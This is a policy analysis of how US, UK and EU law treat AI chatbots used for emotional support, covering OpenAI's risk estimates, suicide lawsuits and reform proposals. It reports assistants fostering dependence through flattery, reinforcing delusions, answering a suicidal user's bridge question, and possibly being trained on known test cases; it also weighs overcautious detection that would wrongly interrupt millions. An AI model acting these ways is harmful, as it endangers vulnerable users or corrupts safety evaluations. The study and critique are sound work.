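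From July 2027, California will require companies to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they made and what protocols they use, and the office will publish data from the reports. Companies won't have to report how many users were in danger, how many emergencies the chatbot missed, or whether anyone called the crisis line. A high referral count could therefore mean that a company has many distressed users or that its chatbot is overcautious.

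## ChatGPT and other general-purpose assistants

Whether a product is a medical device depends first on its intended purpose, and companies sell ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for almost any use. Even if many people confide in these assistants, their makers can truthfully say they never intended them to treat anyone. US, UK and EU regulators have so far not regulated the assistants as medical devices. That position is legally defensible, but it becomes less so as companies add health features.

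### Over a million people a week

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) provides the best-known figures on users at risk, estimating what share of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of serious trouble. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025), so even a tiny percentage represents many people.

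| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The three groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. Each figure could also be much too high or much too low. OpenAI warns that small changes in how it measures such rare cases can change the result a lot, and that its detection system has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. The suicide figure also leaves out people who only hint at their plans.

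The number of ChatGPT users with explicit signs of suicidal planning in a single week is nearly twice the number of people NHS Talking Therapies treats in a year. Device law does not regulate this use of ChatGPT. These numbers don't show that ChatGPT makes anyone suicidal, because about one US adult in twenty has serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, and any product this popular will have many such users.

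The estimates are more than a year old. In January 2026, OpenAI said that over 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. If the shares in the table still hold, every extra 100 million weekly users would include about 150,000 people with explicit signs of suicidal planning.

### What OpenAI intends, in the FDA's sense

The FDA notes in its 2025 background paper that a regulation, 21 CFR 801.4, defines intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for a product's labelling. An outsider's likely conclusions from OpenAI's conduct therefore matter more than its managers' private hopes.

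#### Knowing is not intending

OpenAI knows that people use ChatGPT for support, because it counts them. Under the regulation, a maker's knowledge that people use a product for an unadvertised purpose can be evidence of intent. In 2021, the FDA added that knowledge alone does not give a device a new intended use. But this protection applies only when the agency has already authorised the product or exempted it from 510(k) review, and only when healthcare providers use it in the new way, and ChatGPT meets neither condition.

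OpenAI would do better to rely on *Action on Smoking and Health v. Harris* (1980), in which campaigners argued that cigarettes were legally drugs because people smoked them for their effects on the body. A federal appeals court upheld the FDA's refusal to regulate them, holding that consumers' use of a product can prove the seller's intent on its own only if they use it almost exclusively for the relevant purpose. The statute uses the same word, "intended", for drugs and devices. People use ChatGPT mostly for other things, such as writing and looking up information, so the FDA would need more than usage figures to prove intent.

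#### Statements and safety training

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in August 2025 that many people effectively use ChatGPT as a therapist or life coach, and that this can be really good. The company launched GPT-5 that month, calling it its best model yet for health questions. In the October document, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT can give people "a supportive space" to process their feelings, which is roughly what a wellness app offers. However, its usage policies bar tailored medical advice without a licensed professional, and OpenAI does not in any of these statements promise to treat an illness.

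ChatGPT's training is harder to reconcile with a non-medical purpose. OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians to teach it to recognise distress, calm conversations down and direct people to professional care. Training a product to respond to psychosis doesn't mean that the company intends people with psychosis to use it, though a critic could argue that it does. A bar doesn't become an addiction clinic by training its staff to notice when someone has had too much to drink. Treating such training as evidence of a medical purpose would also be bad policy, because a company could then stay outside device law by not training its assistant to respond to distress.

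But one of OpenAI's examples goes further than a referral. A frightened user believes aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The sample reply gently rejects the belief, takes the user through a grounding exercise (naming things they can see, then breathing slowly), explains how stress can produce such feelings and suggests professional help. Therapists use grounding exercises with patients. To keep the model well away from treatment, OpenAI could have it stop at the referral, although the longer reply is probably better for the user.

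#### ChatGPT Health

Health features give the FDA more grounds for treating a general-purpose assistant as a medical device. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space in ChatGPT where people can connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health. Anthropic announced similar connections for Claude a few days later. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health supports medical care and is not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

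If a woman connects her prescriptions and sleep data to ChatGPT Health and asks why her mood has got worse since her doctor changed her antidepressant, a useful answer will interpret her records and suggest an explanation. The company built the feature to do this, so it can't easily claim that it didn't intend this use. The disclaimer is still some evidence of what the company intends, but the design is evidence against it. An advertisement showing someone managing their depression with ChatGPT Health would probably establish a medical purpose, at least for that feature.

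OpenAI could not rely on the exclusion Congress wrote for clinical decision support, which covers only software that gives recommendations to healthcare professionals and lets them independently review the basis for those recommendations. Software that makes a suggestion about an antidepressant could therefore be regulated as a device when the user is a patient but not when the user is a psychiatrist. However, the FDA has a policy of not enforcing device rules against software that matches a checklist of symptoms to possible conditions and advises when to see a doctor. OpenAI might argue that some of ChatGPT's health answers are no riskier than that.

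#### One product, many functions

Because the FDA regulates software function by function, it could treat ChatGPT Health, a separate feature, as a device without reviewing ChatGPT's help with spreadsheets. This approach works badly for ordinary ChatGPT, where one model produces every response. A student can start by working on an essay and be writing about suicide an hour later without switching features. No separate part of the software provides therapy, so the FDA would have to define the therapy function by the subject of the conversation.

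The FDA's leaders have shown no wish to regulate general-purpose assistants. As FDA commissioner, Martin Makary said in January 2026 that software that simply provides information, such as ChatGPT, does not need FDA regulation. That is more a statement of policy than an interpretation of the statute, since a diagnostic device can also produce information about one person's illness. For now, ordinary ChatGPT is probably not a medical device and ChatGPT Health might be one, but the FDA probably won't pursue the question.

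### Britain and the EU

The UK's test could cover more products, because the MHRA can consider how people actually use them. But it considers what typical users understand a product to be for, and a typical ChatGPT user isn't looking for treatment. In 2023, the MHRA wrote that a language model offered only for general purposes, without medical claims, is unlikely to be a medical device, while one that a developer adapts or directs towards a medical purpose probably is. ChatGPT Health looks more like the second kind. OpenAI didn't launch it in the UK, Switzerland or the European Economic Area, perhaps because of device law, though data protection law may have mattered as much.

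In the EU, general-purpose software is not a medical device under recital 19 of the Medical Device Regulation, even when people use it in healthcare. The AI Act partly makes up for this by regulating the models that chatbots run on. Since August 2025, companies that release general-purpose models have had to document them, give information to businesses that build on them, and publish a summary of the training data.

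Stricter duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The biggest assistants run on models of this size. Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce any systemic risks they find. They must also track and report serious incidents, which include a death or serious harm to health that an AI system causes directly or indirectly. A suicide linked to ChatGPT could therefore be reportable in the EU even though ChatGPT is not a medical device.

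However, these rules were not written with distressed users in mind. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which most large developers follow to show that they comply, lists four risks that companies must always examine: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control over the AI, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Only manipulation resembles what can go wrong in a conversation about suicide. A company can also meet every duty without showing that its assistant helps depressed users.

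### How the models behave

How urgent this is depends on how the assistants behave, and published tests of them soon go out of date. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, told GPT-4 and Llama 3 to stay within the FDA's criteria for decision support that isn't a device, and then described patients to them. Both models stayed within the criteria for preventive care. In emergencies, all of GPT-4's replies and about half of Llama 3's included the kind of specific, urgent direction that the FDA associates with devices. So a general-purpose model may not keep to a non-medical role even when instructed to. This doesn't prove that its maker intended a medical use, which US law requires for a product to count as a device, and most of the scenarios were medical emergencies, not therapy.

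Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) studied LLMs as therapists in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*. They first gave models short descriptions of people with different conditions and asked, for example, how willing the model would be to work closely with the person. The models showed more stigma towards people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence than towards people with depression, and newer and larger models did no better.

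The team then wrote messages that a patient with suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania or OCD might send, and judged the replies against standards from therapy guidelines. In one message, someone who has just lost their job asks about tall bridges in New York. Some chatbots offered sympathy and then answered the question. The models replied appropriately less than 80% of the time, compared with 93% for a small group of human therapists. Several commercial therapy chatbots did worse than the general models, so a product built for therapy is not necessarily safer.

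Two of the paper's co-authors, William Agnew and Desmond Ong, told the FDA's advisers in November 2025 that general-purpose models can reinforce delusions and have given dangerous guidance on self-harm. OpenAI had changed its model by then. By OpenAI's own scoring, the October version of GPT-5 was 92% compliant with the behaviour the company wanted on more than 1,000 difficult conversations involving psychosis, mania and similar problems, up from 27% for the previous version. The score rose from 77% to 91% on suicide and self-harm, and from 50% to 97% on emotional reliance.

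OpenAI wrote the standard, chose the conversations and graded most of them automatically, so these scores are not independent evidence of safety. They also don't mean that ChatGPT fails 9% of suicidal users, because OpenAI picked conversations that models tend to get wrong. Clinicians who rated real replies saw a smaller gain, with 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than from the older GPT-4o. They agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, which could make it hard for regulators to set a pass mark.

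The most relevant independent test from 2026 is *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, by Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York. They wrote 60 patient scenarios and varied details such as the patient's sex and race, which gave 960 replies. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in about half of the true emergencies. Its crisis message for suicidal users appeared inconsistently, and was less likely to appear when the user described a specific method, when the danger is usually greater. A fixed list of scenarios can't show how often this happens to real users, but a safeguard that works better in the less dangerous case has a serious fault.

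Companies have released newer models since then, so this result also describes only the models available at the time. Assistants probably handle an open statement of suicidal intent much better now than in early 2025. Danger that builds up slowly seems harder for them to handle. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards could break down in long conversations and that its filters sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. It later reported over 95% reliability on difficult long conversations and added "safety summaries" that carry warning signs forward. OpenAI still describes spotting risk that only becomes clear over time as a difficult, long-term challenge.

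### The case for treating assistants as devices

The best-known argument for device regulation is *Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices* (2023), in which Gilbert, Harvey and colleagues wrote that chatbots giving medical advice need approval and that the models of the time could not have earned it. Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues, including Gilbert, applied similar reasoning to mental health in 2025, arguing that a chatbot that acts as a therapist should count as a medical device whatever its disclaimer says. Applied to assistants like ChatGPT, the argument goes roughly like this:

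1. If people predictably use software to diagnose or treat illness, it should have to meet device rules, whatever its maker calls it.
2. People use general-purpose assistants this way in very large numbers, and the makers know it.
3. A bad answer can contribute to someone's death.
4. The makers control how their assistants respond, so they can either prove that this use is safe and effective or prevent it.

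If all four are true, makers should need authorisation before their assistants discuss a user's depression in the way a therapist would.

The third premise is hard to dispute. The second is true of some users, but much of what people call emotional support is a conversation about a break-up or a bad week, which doesn't require a medical device. The first is a claim about what the law should be, at least in the United States, where device status depends on intent. It also needs some limit, because people predictably use search engines and library books to treat themselves. The natural limit is to cover only products that, like an assistant, reply to the individual and keep the conversation going. A book can't do that, which seems a good enough reason to treat the two differently.

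Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. A device trial needs a stated condition, a group of patients and something to compare the treatment with, and ChatGPT has none of these. The same person could use it for study, companionship and counselling in one evening, and a trial in people with moderate depression would provide little evidence about its effects on someone who is manic. Supporters can reply that a regulator could test particular situations, such as how the assistant responds to a suicidal teenager. Such tests would work for safety but wouldn't show that the assistant relieves depression, and device law requires evidence of benefit as well as safety.

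Preventing the use altogether would also cause harm. A detector that found every one of the 1.2 million weekly users with explicit signs of suicidal planning, but wrongly flagged just 1% of everyone else, would interrupt about 8 million people who were not in danger, or nearly seven for each person who was. If the assistant refused to continue with all of them, many would learn to avoid the subject, including some of those at risk. A company facing penalties for unauthorised therapy would have a strong incentive to make the detector this sensitive.

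People would also lose something they value. Many people with a mental illness get no treatment, and a free assistant that will talk at 3 a.m. is hard to replace. How much the loss matters depends on whether the conversations help. User satisfaction is weak evidence that they do, because an assistant that agrees too readily will also satisfy users. But the companies shouldn't be the only ones expected to provide evidence. A regulator that cuts off a service used by millions should have some idea of what those people will do instead.

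Makary's FDA would add that it doesn't have the staff to review each new version of each assistant. This objection seems weaker than it first appears, because a handful of companies make the assistants that most people use, while there are tens of thousands of mental health apps. A regulator that had to choose would cover far more distressed users by watching those companies than by reviewing wellness apps one at a time.

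The argument for device regulation is therefore much more convincing for separate features such as ChatGPT Health, which have a purpose that can be defined and tested, than for the whole assistant. Supporters of regulation are right that disclaimers shouldn't decide everything, but device law has no good way to judge the effectiveness of a product with no particular purpose.

### Suing OpenAI

US courts are taking on some of the oversight that regulators have declined. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old for whom California's Adam's Law is named, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over his suicide. Their *First Amended Complaint* accuses the company of selling a defectively designed product, failing to warn users and acting negligently. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In a November 2025 filing, the company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more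 than 100 times, and that he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

If the first figure is right, it may help OpenAI less than the company hopes, because the Koko trial found that most people in crisis don't expect to use a service they are referred to. A lawyer for the family could also ask why the conversation continued after the first few dozen referrals. His earlier suicidal thoughts are a stronger defence. The family must show that ChatGPT contributed to the death, which is very hard to prove when the person was already at risk.

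On 3 February 2026, a California judge granted a petition to coordinate the Raine case with others like it (Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026)). Of the eight cases the lawyers described in requesting this, five involved deaths, of people aged 16 to 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026)). In July, lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more lawsuits (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026)), and by 1 December the group had grown to 33 (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026)). One of the newest lawsuits is about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork. His father alleges that when Mathias wrote about suicide, ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor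 alerted emergency services.

#### Product or service

What a family suing OpenAI has to prove depends on whether ChatGPT is legally a product or a service. If it is a product, the family can sue under strict liability, which requires showing that a defect caused the harm but not that the company was careless. If it is a service, as OpenAI argues, the family generally has to prove negligence. Focal News describes this as a central question in the San Francisco cases, and it was still open in early December 2026. OpenAI has also argued that ChatGPT is a service in a Florida federal court, in suits over a mass shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

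The most useful ruling so far came early in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the Florida case about Character.AI that also raised the question of free speech. The judge allowed product liability claims over a 14-year-old's death to proceed, treating the app as a product where the claims arose from defects in the app itself "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court has reviewed the judge's reasoning, which doesn't bind California's courts.

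The distinction between design and ideas will be hard to apply to ChatGPT. Weak age checks and the lack of any way to end a dangerous conversation are clearly design choices, while a sentence that presents death as noble looks like an idea. But the families' main complaint is that OpenAI trained the model to be warm and agreeable, and that this training produced the sentence. A court would have to decide whether a trained tendency is part of the product's design or part of what it expresses. Treating it as design seems better, because people at OpenAI chose the training but not the words.

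A federal case over a man who killed his mother and then himself is also going ahead. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause it while the state cases continue, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). His ruling dealt with the overlap between the lawsuits and didn't decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

#### The states' claims

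State attorneys general have instead sued OpenAI, starting with Florida in June 2026. Eight more states followed on 14 October. Each state sued in its own courts, so similar complaints may get different rulings. The states' main accusation is that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they weren't (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also accuse it of using sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to make users dependent.

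These suits don't require anyone to decide what ChatGPT is for. Consumer protection law applies to a company's promise that its assistant is safe, and a company can't sell an assistant to families without making that promise, even if it avoids device law by saying little about medical uses. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy have also raised licensing law, alleging that ChatGPT effectively practised medicine without a licence when it planned how she should reduce her medication.

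Lawsuits can change a product long before a verdict. OpenAI announced parental controls within about a week of the Raine family's complaint, and its October 2025 safety work followed soon after. The company might have done these things anyway, but the timing suggests that the suit at least sped them up. However, a lawsuit requires that someone has already been hurt, and that their family can find the chat history and a lawyer. The suits may also discourage openness. OpenAI's estimate of 1.2 million suicidal users a week is one of the few public facts about how people in crisis use assistants, but it is also good evidence for plaintiffs that the company knew about these users. Competitors may therefore decide that it is safer not to make such estimates.

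## One chatbot tested under each set of rules, and proposals to close the gaps

The differences between these rules are easiest to see with a single product. Suppose a company builds a chatbot on a language model. When a user mentions a worry, the chatbot asks them to write down the thought behind it, weigh the evidence for and against that thought, and try out a fairer version. These are standard CBT exercises, and no clinician takes part. The chatbot can also help with emails and recipes, so the company could honestly sell it as a general-purpose assistant. Only the company's description of the chatbot changes between the rows below.

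| Description | FDA | MHRA (Great Britain) | EU device law | EU AI Act | Illinois | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) "Relax and manage stress" | Probably not a device | Probably not a device | Not a device | Must disclose that it is AI | Unclear | Unclear |
| (b) "Support for low mood" | Unclear | Probably a device, class I | Unclear | Unclear, follows device law | Probably banned | Probably covered |
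| (c) "Treats major depression" | Device, needs authorisation | Device, class I | Device, class IIa or higher | High-risk from August 2028 | Banned | Covered |
| (d) General-purpose assistant, no mental health claim | Probably not a device | Probably not a device | Not a device | Must disclose that it is AI | Probably allowed | Unclear |

Cells that begin with "probably" or "unclear" are judgements that a regulator could reasonably reject. "Covered" in Utah means the company must follow the state's disclosure and data rules.

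### Where the answers differ

The claim to treat major depression leaves the least legal doubt, but its consequences vary most between jurisdictions. The company would need FDA authorisation in the United States and a notified body's certificate in the EU. In Great Britain it could self-certify the chatbot, but selling it through an ordinary app store would usually bring in the EU rules. Illinois would ban the chatbot even with FDA authorisation, unless a court decided that federal law overrides the ban.

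Regulators treat "low mood" differently because it is both an everyday phrase and a main symptom of depression. The MHRA considers it a medical purpose if the maker implies that users could include people with diagnosable depression, which a chatbot open to everyone can hardly avoid implying. The FDA's wellness policy lists stress, sleep and self-esteem as acceptable subjects, but not mood. The company could reply that low mood is not a disease and that the list may only give examples. It could also rely on the exclusion Congress wrote for healthy-lifestyle software, but it would have to argue that an exercise taken from depression treatment is unrelated to the condition.

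Illinois differs from the others on the stress chatbot because its definition of therapy includes services that "improve" mental health. *Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health Services Under Illinois Public Act 104‐0054* notes that the Act is unclear on how to classify psychoeducational materials or mood check-ins. A guided stress exercise is similar to both.

### Adding a questionnaire or an NHS contract

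Now suppose the company keeps the stress description but changes one thing. In the first version, the chatbot opens with the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire and lets people continue whatever their score. In the second, an NHS service pays to offer the chatbot to its patients, and there is no questionnaire.

| Rules | Stress chatbot with a PHQ-9 | Stress chatbot with an NHS contract |
|---|---|---|
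| FDA | Moves to unclear | No change |
| MHRA | Becomes a device, class I or IIa | Probably becomes a device, class I |
| EU device law | Moves to unclear | No change |
| EU AI Act | Moves to unclear | No change |
| Illinois | Moves to probably banned | No change |
| Utah | Moves to probably covered | No change |

Adding the questionnaire changes every cell in the table because it suggests that the company expects depressed users. In Britain, it can make the chatbot a medical device even if the questionnaire is not one itself. The MHRA gives an example of a PHQ-9 that is too simple to be a device because users can check the score themselves. But including the PHQ-9 implies that the whole product has a medical purpose, and the chatbot is complex enough to qualify. If the software also told users that they may be depressed, the MHRA could treat this as a diagnosis and put the product in class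 IIa.

The NHS contract changes the answer only under the UK rules, because the MHRA treats use by an NHS service as a sign of medical purpose. The company would also have to meet the NHS's own standards.

For a general-purpose assistant, the equivalent change is adding a health feature. OpenAI confirmed that it would not offer ChatGPT Health in the UK or the EU until it had worked through additional compliance measures, according to *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK* (Pye, 2026).

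### Words, use and the burden of proof

EU device law relies most heavily on what the maker says. The FDA also starts from the maker's claims, but can use the product's design as evidence against them. The MHRA gives more weight to who uses and recommends the product, and Utah considers what a reasonable person would believe. In Illinois, the purpose of the service matters more than its label. The AI Act mostly follows device law, except for listed techniques such as inferring emotions from a voice.

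A company that says its chatbot treats depression must convince the FDA or a notified body before anyone uses it. In Great Britain the company must hold the evidence, but nobody outside the company has to read it before the chatbot is used. If the company claims only to help with stress, the FDA would have to show that the company intends a medical use. A company can therefore avoid proving anything by claiming less, even if its users are just as ill.

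Utah partly reverses this, because a company that wants the state's legal defence must prove it followed its own safety policy. *Governing AI for Mental Health* points out that the law does not define meaningful clinical involvement, so a developer could qualify with very little input from professionals. In Illinois, evidence that the chatbot works would not help the company.

### Judging products by what they do

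The most direct remedy is for regulators to ignore how a company describes its product, as Ostermann and colleagues propose for therapy-like language models in *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (2025). The device-law answers in row (c) of the first table would then apply to all four rows, and the company would gain nothing by calling its CBT exercises stress relief.

The cost would be very high. *Digital Mental Health Tools and AI Therapy Chatbots* puts the number of AI-based mental health apps at about 20,000 in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Most companies could not pay for a trial and would probably remove the exercises or close.

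The strongest objection is that users would move to something worse. The main evidence is Slingshot's survey of former Ash users in the UK, since published as *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)* (Stamatis, Kruzan and colleagues, 2026). More of them came to rely on general-purpose AI than on professional care. Just 18% of those who used general-purpose AI for support said they chose it because it felt more helpful than the alternatives.

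But only 5.3% of the people Slingshot invited responded, and they had typically used Ash for ten sessions, compared with two for those who didn't respond. The survey therefore shows what some committed users did, but little about typical users. Most of the paper's authors also worked for Slingshot. About 16% of the written comments described general-purpose AI as comparable to Ash or good enough, so the loss was not equally serious for everyone.

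The objection also depends on general-purpose assistants staying exempt. Ostermann and colleagues' rule would cover them whenever they act as therapists, but small specialised apps are easier to regulate. A regulator that started with the apps and never reached the assistants would cause the shift that critics fear.

### A basic safety standard for wellness chatbots

A less burdensome option is to require safety from every chatbot that offers emotional support, and proof of benefit only from those that claim to treat illness. *Governing AI for Mental Health* argues for a federal framework. Lawmakers could build a standard by making Utah's optional safety policy compulsory. Aubrey Shick told the FDA's advisers in 2025 that safety requirements should match the level of risk, so a breathing app could face lighter requirements than a chatbot.

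In the United States, Congress would have to pass such a standard, because the FDA has no power over software within the healthy-lifestyle exclusion. The cost to companies would depend mostly on whether a person has to respond when a user is in danger. Chase Chick of Gray Sky AI wants a licensed clinician behind any AI product that gives healthcare-related support. When asked how to stop companies from hiring too few, he said the rules should require enough professionals for the number of users, according to the FDA minutes.

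That could take many counsellors. Suppose a chatbot has a million weekly users and 0.15% of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT. If a counsellor spent half an hour on each of those 1,500 people, the company would need about 20 full-time counsellors. If its detector also wrongly flagged 1% of the other users, it would need about 130 more. A standard that required automatic detection and a well-designed referral would be much cheaper but would protect people less.

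The most serious objection is that users might take "meets the federal safety standard" to mean that the chatbot works. Warnings may not correct this. Tom Maddox, a member of the FDA's committee, argued that reminders alone cannot overcome people's tendency to trust automated systems, and that regulators may need to limit what those systems do. Even so, a safety standard seems the most worthwhile of these proposals, because it would cover the stress chatbot and the general-purpose assistant without anyone having to prove what their makers intended.

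### Licensing AI like a clinician

Some researchers would replace device review with a licence. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) asked in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* whether it was time to license AI, because large language models don't fit rules designed for narrow tools. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, explains that one company may build the model, another adapt it and a third add plug-ins, leaving it unclear who is accountable. According to Medical Dialogues, the licensing proposal would make the supervising clinician and institution liable for high-risk functions, and the developer liable for lower-risk functions that the AI performs with some autonomy.

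Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel developed the idea in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, which *JAMA* published on 29 April 2026. Bergman described the process to Penn LDI, using the example of an AI system that provides primary care in a rural clinic:

1. The system must score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, and on any relevant specialist exam.
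2. It works under supervision in the clinic, much like a doctor in residency, while clinicians review a set number of its cases.
3. It receives a licence for a defined set of tasks in that setting, which it must renew every year or two.

A new Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the federal health department would run the scheme, funded by developers' fees. Clinics would bear some of the cost, since their staff would supervise the AI and monitor it locally.

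The first step would do little to screen a therapy chatbot, because language models already score higher than doctors on licensing exams. The supervised period would be more useful. At the FDA's 2025 meeting, Patricia Arean, the former National Institute of Mental Health official, suggested a version closer to therapy. Reviewers would assess the development team and read transcripts or simulated sessions, and surveillance would continue afterwards.

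Licensing would help mainly with row (c). A company that sells stress relief doesn't claim to practise anything, so it would have no reason to apply. A federal licence also might not allow AI therapy in Illinois. Bergman wants federal certification to bind the states, but would let them regulate scope of practice and supervision. Illinois could argue that its ban is such a regulation, so Congress would need to specify which law prevails.

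The strongest objection is about accountability. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) argues that a medical licence binds a person whom a board can question and discipline, while an AI licence binds a company. The article is about a more permissive model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. Under that bill, if the state failed to decide within 90 days, a company would automatically receive a two-year provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026.

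Doctors' representatives have resisted treating AI as a practitioner. In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework under which AI would earn clinical authority through evidence, but it defined licensure as permission for a specific function, "not licensure to practice medicine". In November, *Who can be licensed as a physician?* announced an AMA policy on the limits of AI. A resolution submitted to the AMA in March had called for model legislation to prevent independent licences for AI "providers". The doctors' point about accountability holds even though they have an interest in who may compete with them.

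Emanuel, who co-wrote the licensing proposal, has since questioned the value of human supervision. He and three co-authors argued in *JAMA* in August 2026 that when AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, adding a human to correct it is likely to make results worse, Medical Economics reported. Nobody has shown that AI is consistently better than humans at therapy, so a supervised period still makes sense for a therapy chatbot.

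Utah may legislate first. Its AI office published a draft bill on 24 November 2026 that sorts clinical AI by what it does before a clinician decides, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). A system counts as autonomous if it diagnoses, treats or prescribes without a licensed provider first reviewing "the specific output for the specific individual". A chatbot that treats depression would almost certainly qualify, because no clinician could approve every reply before the patient saw it. The company would be accountable as a provider and could face malpractice claims.

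### Public labels and registers

At the FDA's 2025 meeting, Andy Molnar asked for labels that state each product's intended use, evidence and limitations. On such a label, the stress chatbot's maker might have to state that it has no evidence about depression.

Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association proposed a public list of cleared tools there. The list would cost little because it would be so short, but it would not yet include any generative therapy chatbots, so it could not help anyone choose between the chatbots people actually use. Reviewing the tools that haven't been cleared would take much more work. If 20,000 apps took two working days each, about 180 people would need a year to review them, and many of the apps would have changed by then.

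A register can also mislead people if it doesn't say who checked each product. In Great Britain, the company in row (c) would have to register its chatbot with the MHRA, but it could self-certify it. Each entry would need to state whether an independent body had reviewed the evidence, and for which version.

*Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* proposes a different kind of register, where users, relatives and health professionals could report harm from public chatbots. Including relatives is sensible because a person who has died or become delusional may be unable to report the harm. Without reliable figures on use, the reports could not show how common a problem is, but they could reveal problems that companies had missed or hidden.

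### Access for independent testers

The two MIT speakers who asked the FDA to secure access for outside researchers use simulated people in a laboratory, so they don't need real patients' data. Researchers could run thousands of invented crises through the stress chatbot and the depression chatbot and compare the results. Miguel Amador of Complear Health also wanted shared testing facilities, and independent bodies to help monitor products after launch.

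The conversations would be cheap compared with a clinical trial, and most of the money would pay experts to write realistic cases and grade the replies. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* suggests that technology companies might pay into an independent fund, because good studies would increase public trust. That seems optimistic, because plaintiffs could use a bad result in court.

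The main scientific objection is that simulated patients, like actors playing patients, can't show whether weeks of talking to a chatbot relieve depression or make people dependent. Companies could also train their models on known test cases, so testers would have to keep some cases secret and replace them regularly.

The legal difficulty is getting outside testers access to products that aren't medical devices. The FDA could try to make access a condition of authorising the chatbot in row (c), but it has no similar power over one sold for stress. A voluntary scheme would mostly attract companies that expected to do well in the tests. Large buyers such as the NHS, insurers and employers could open up more chatbots to testing by refusing to pay for any that outsiders cannot test.
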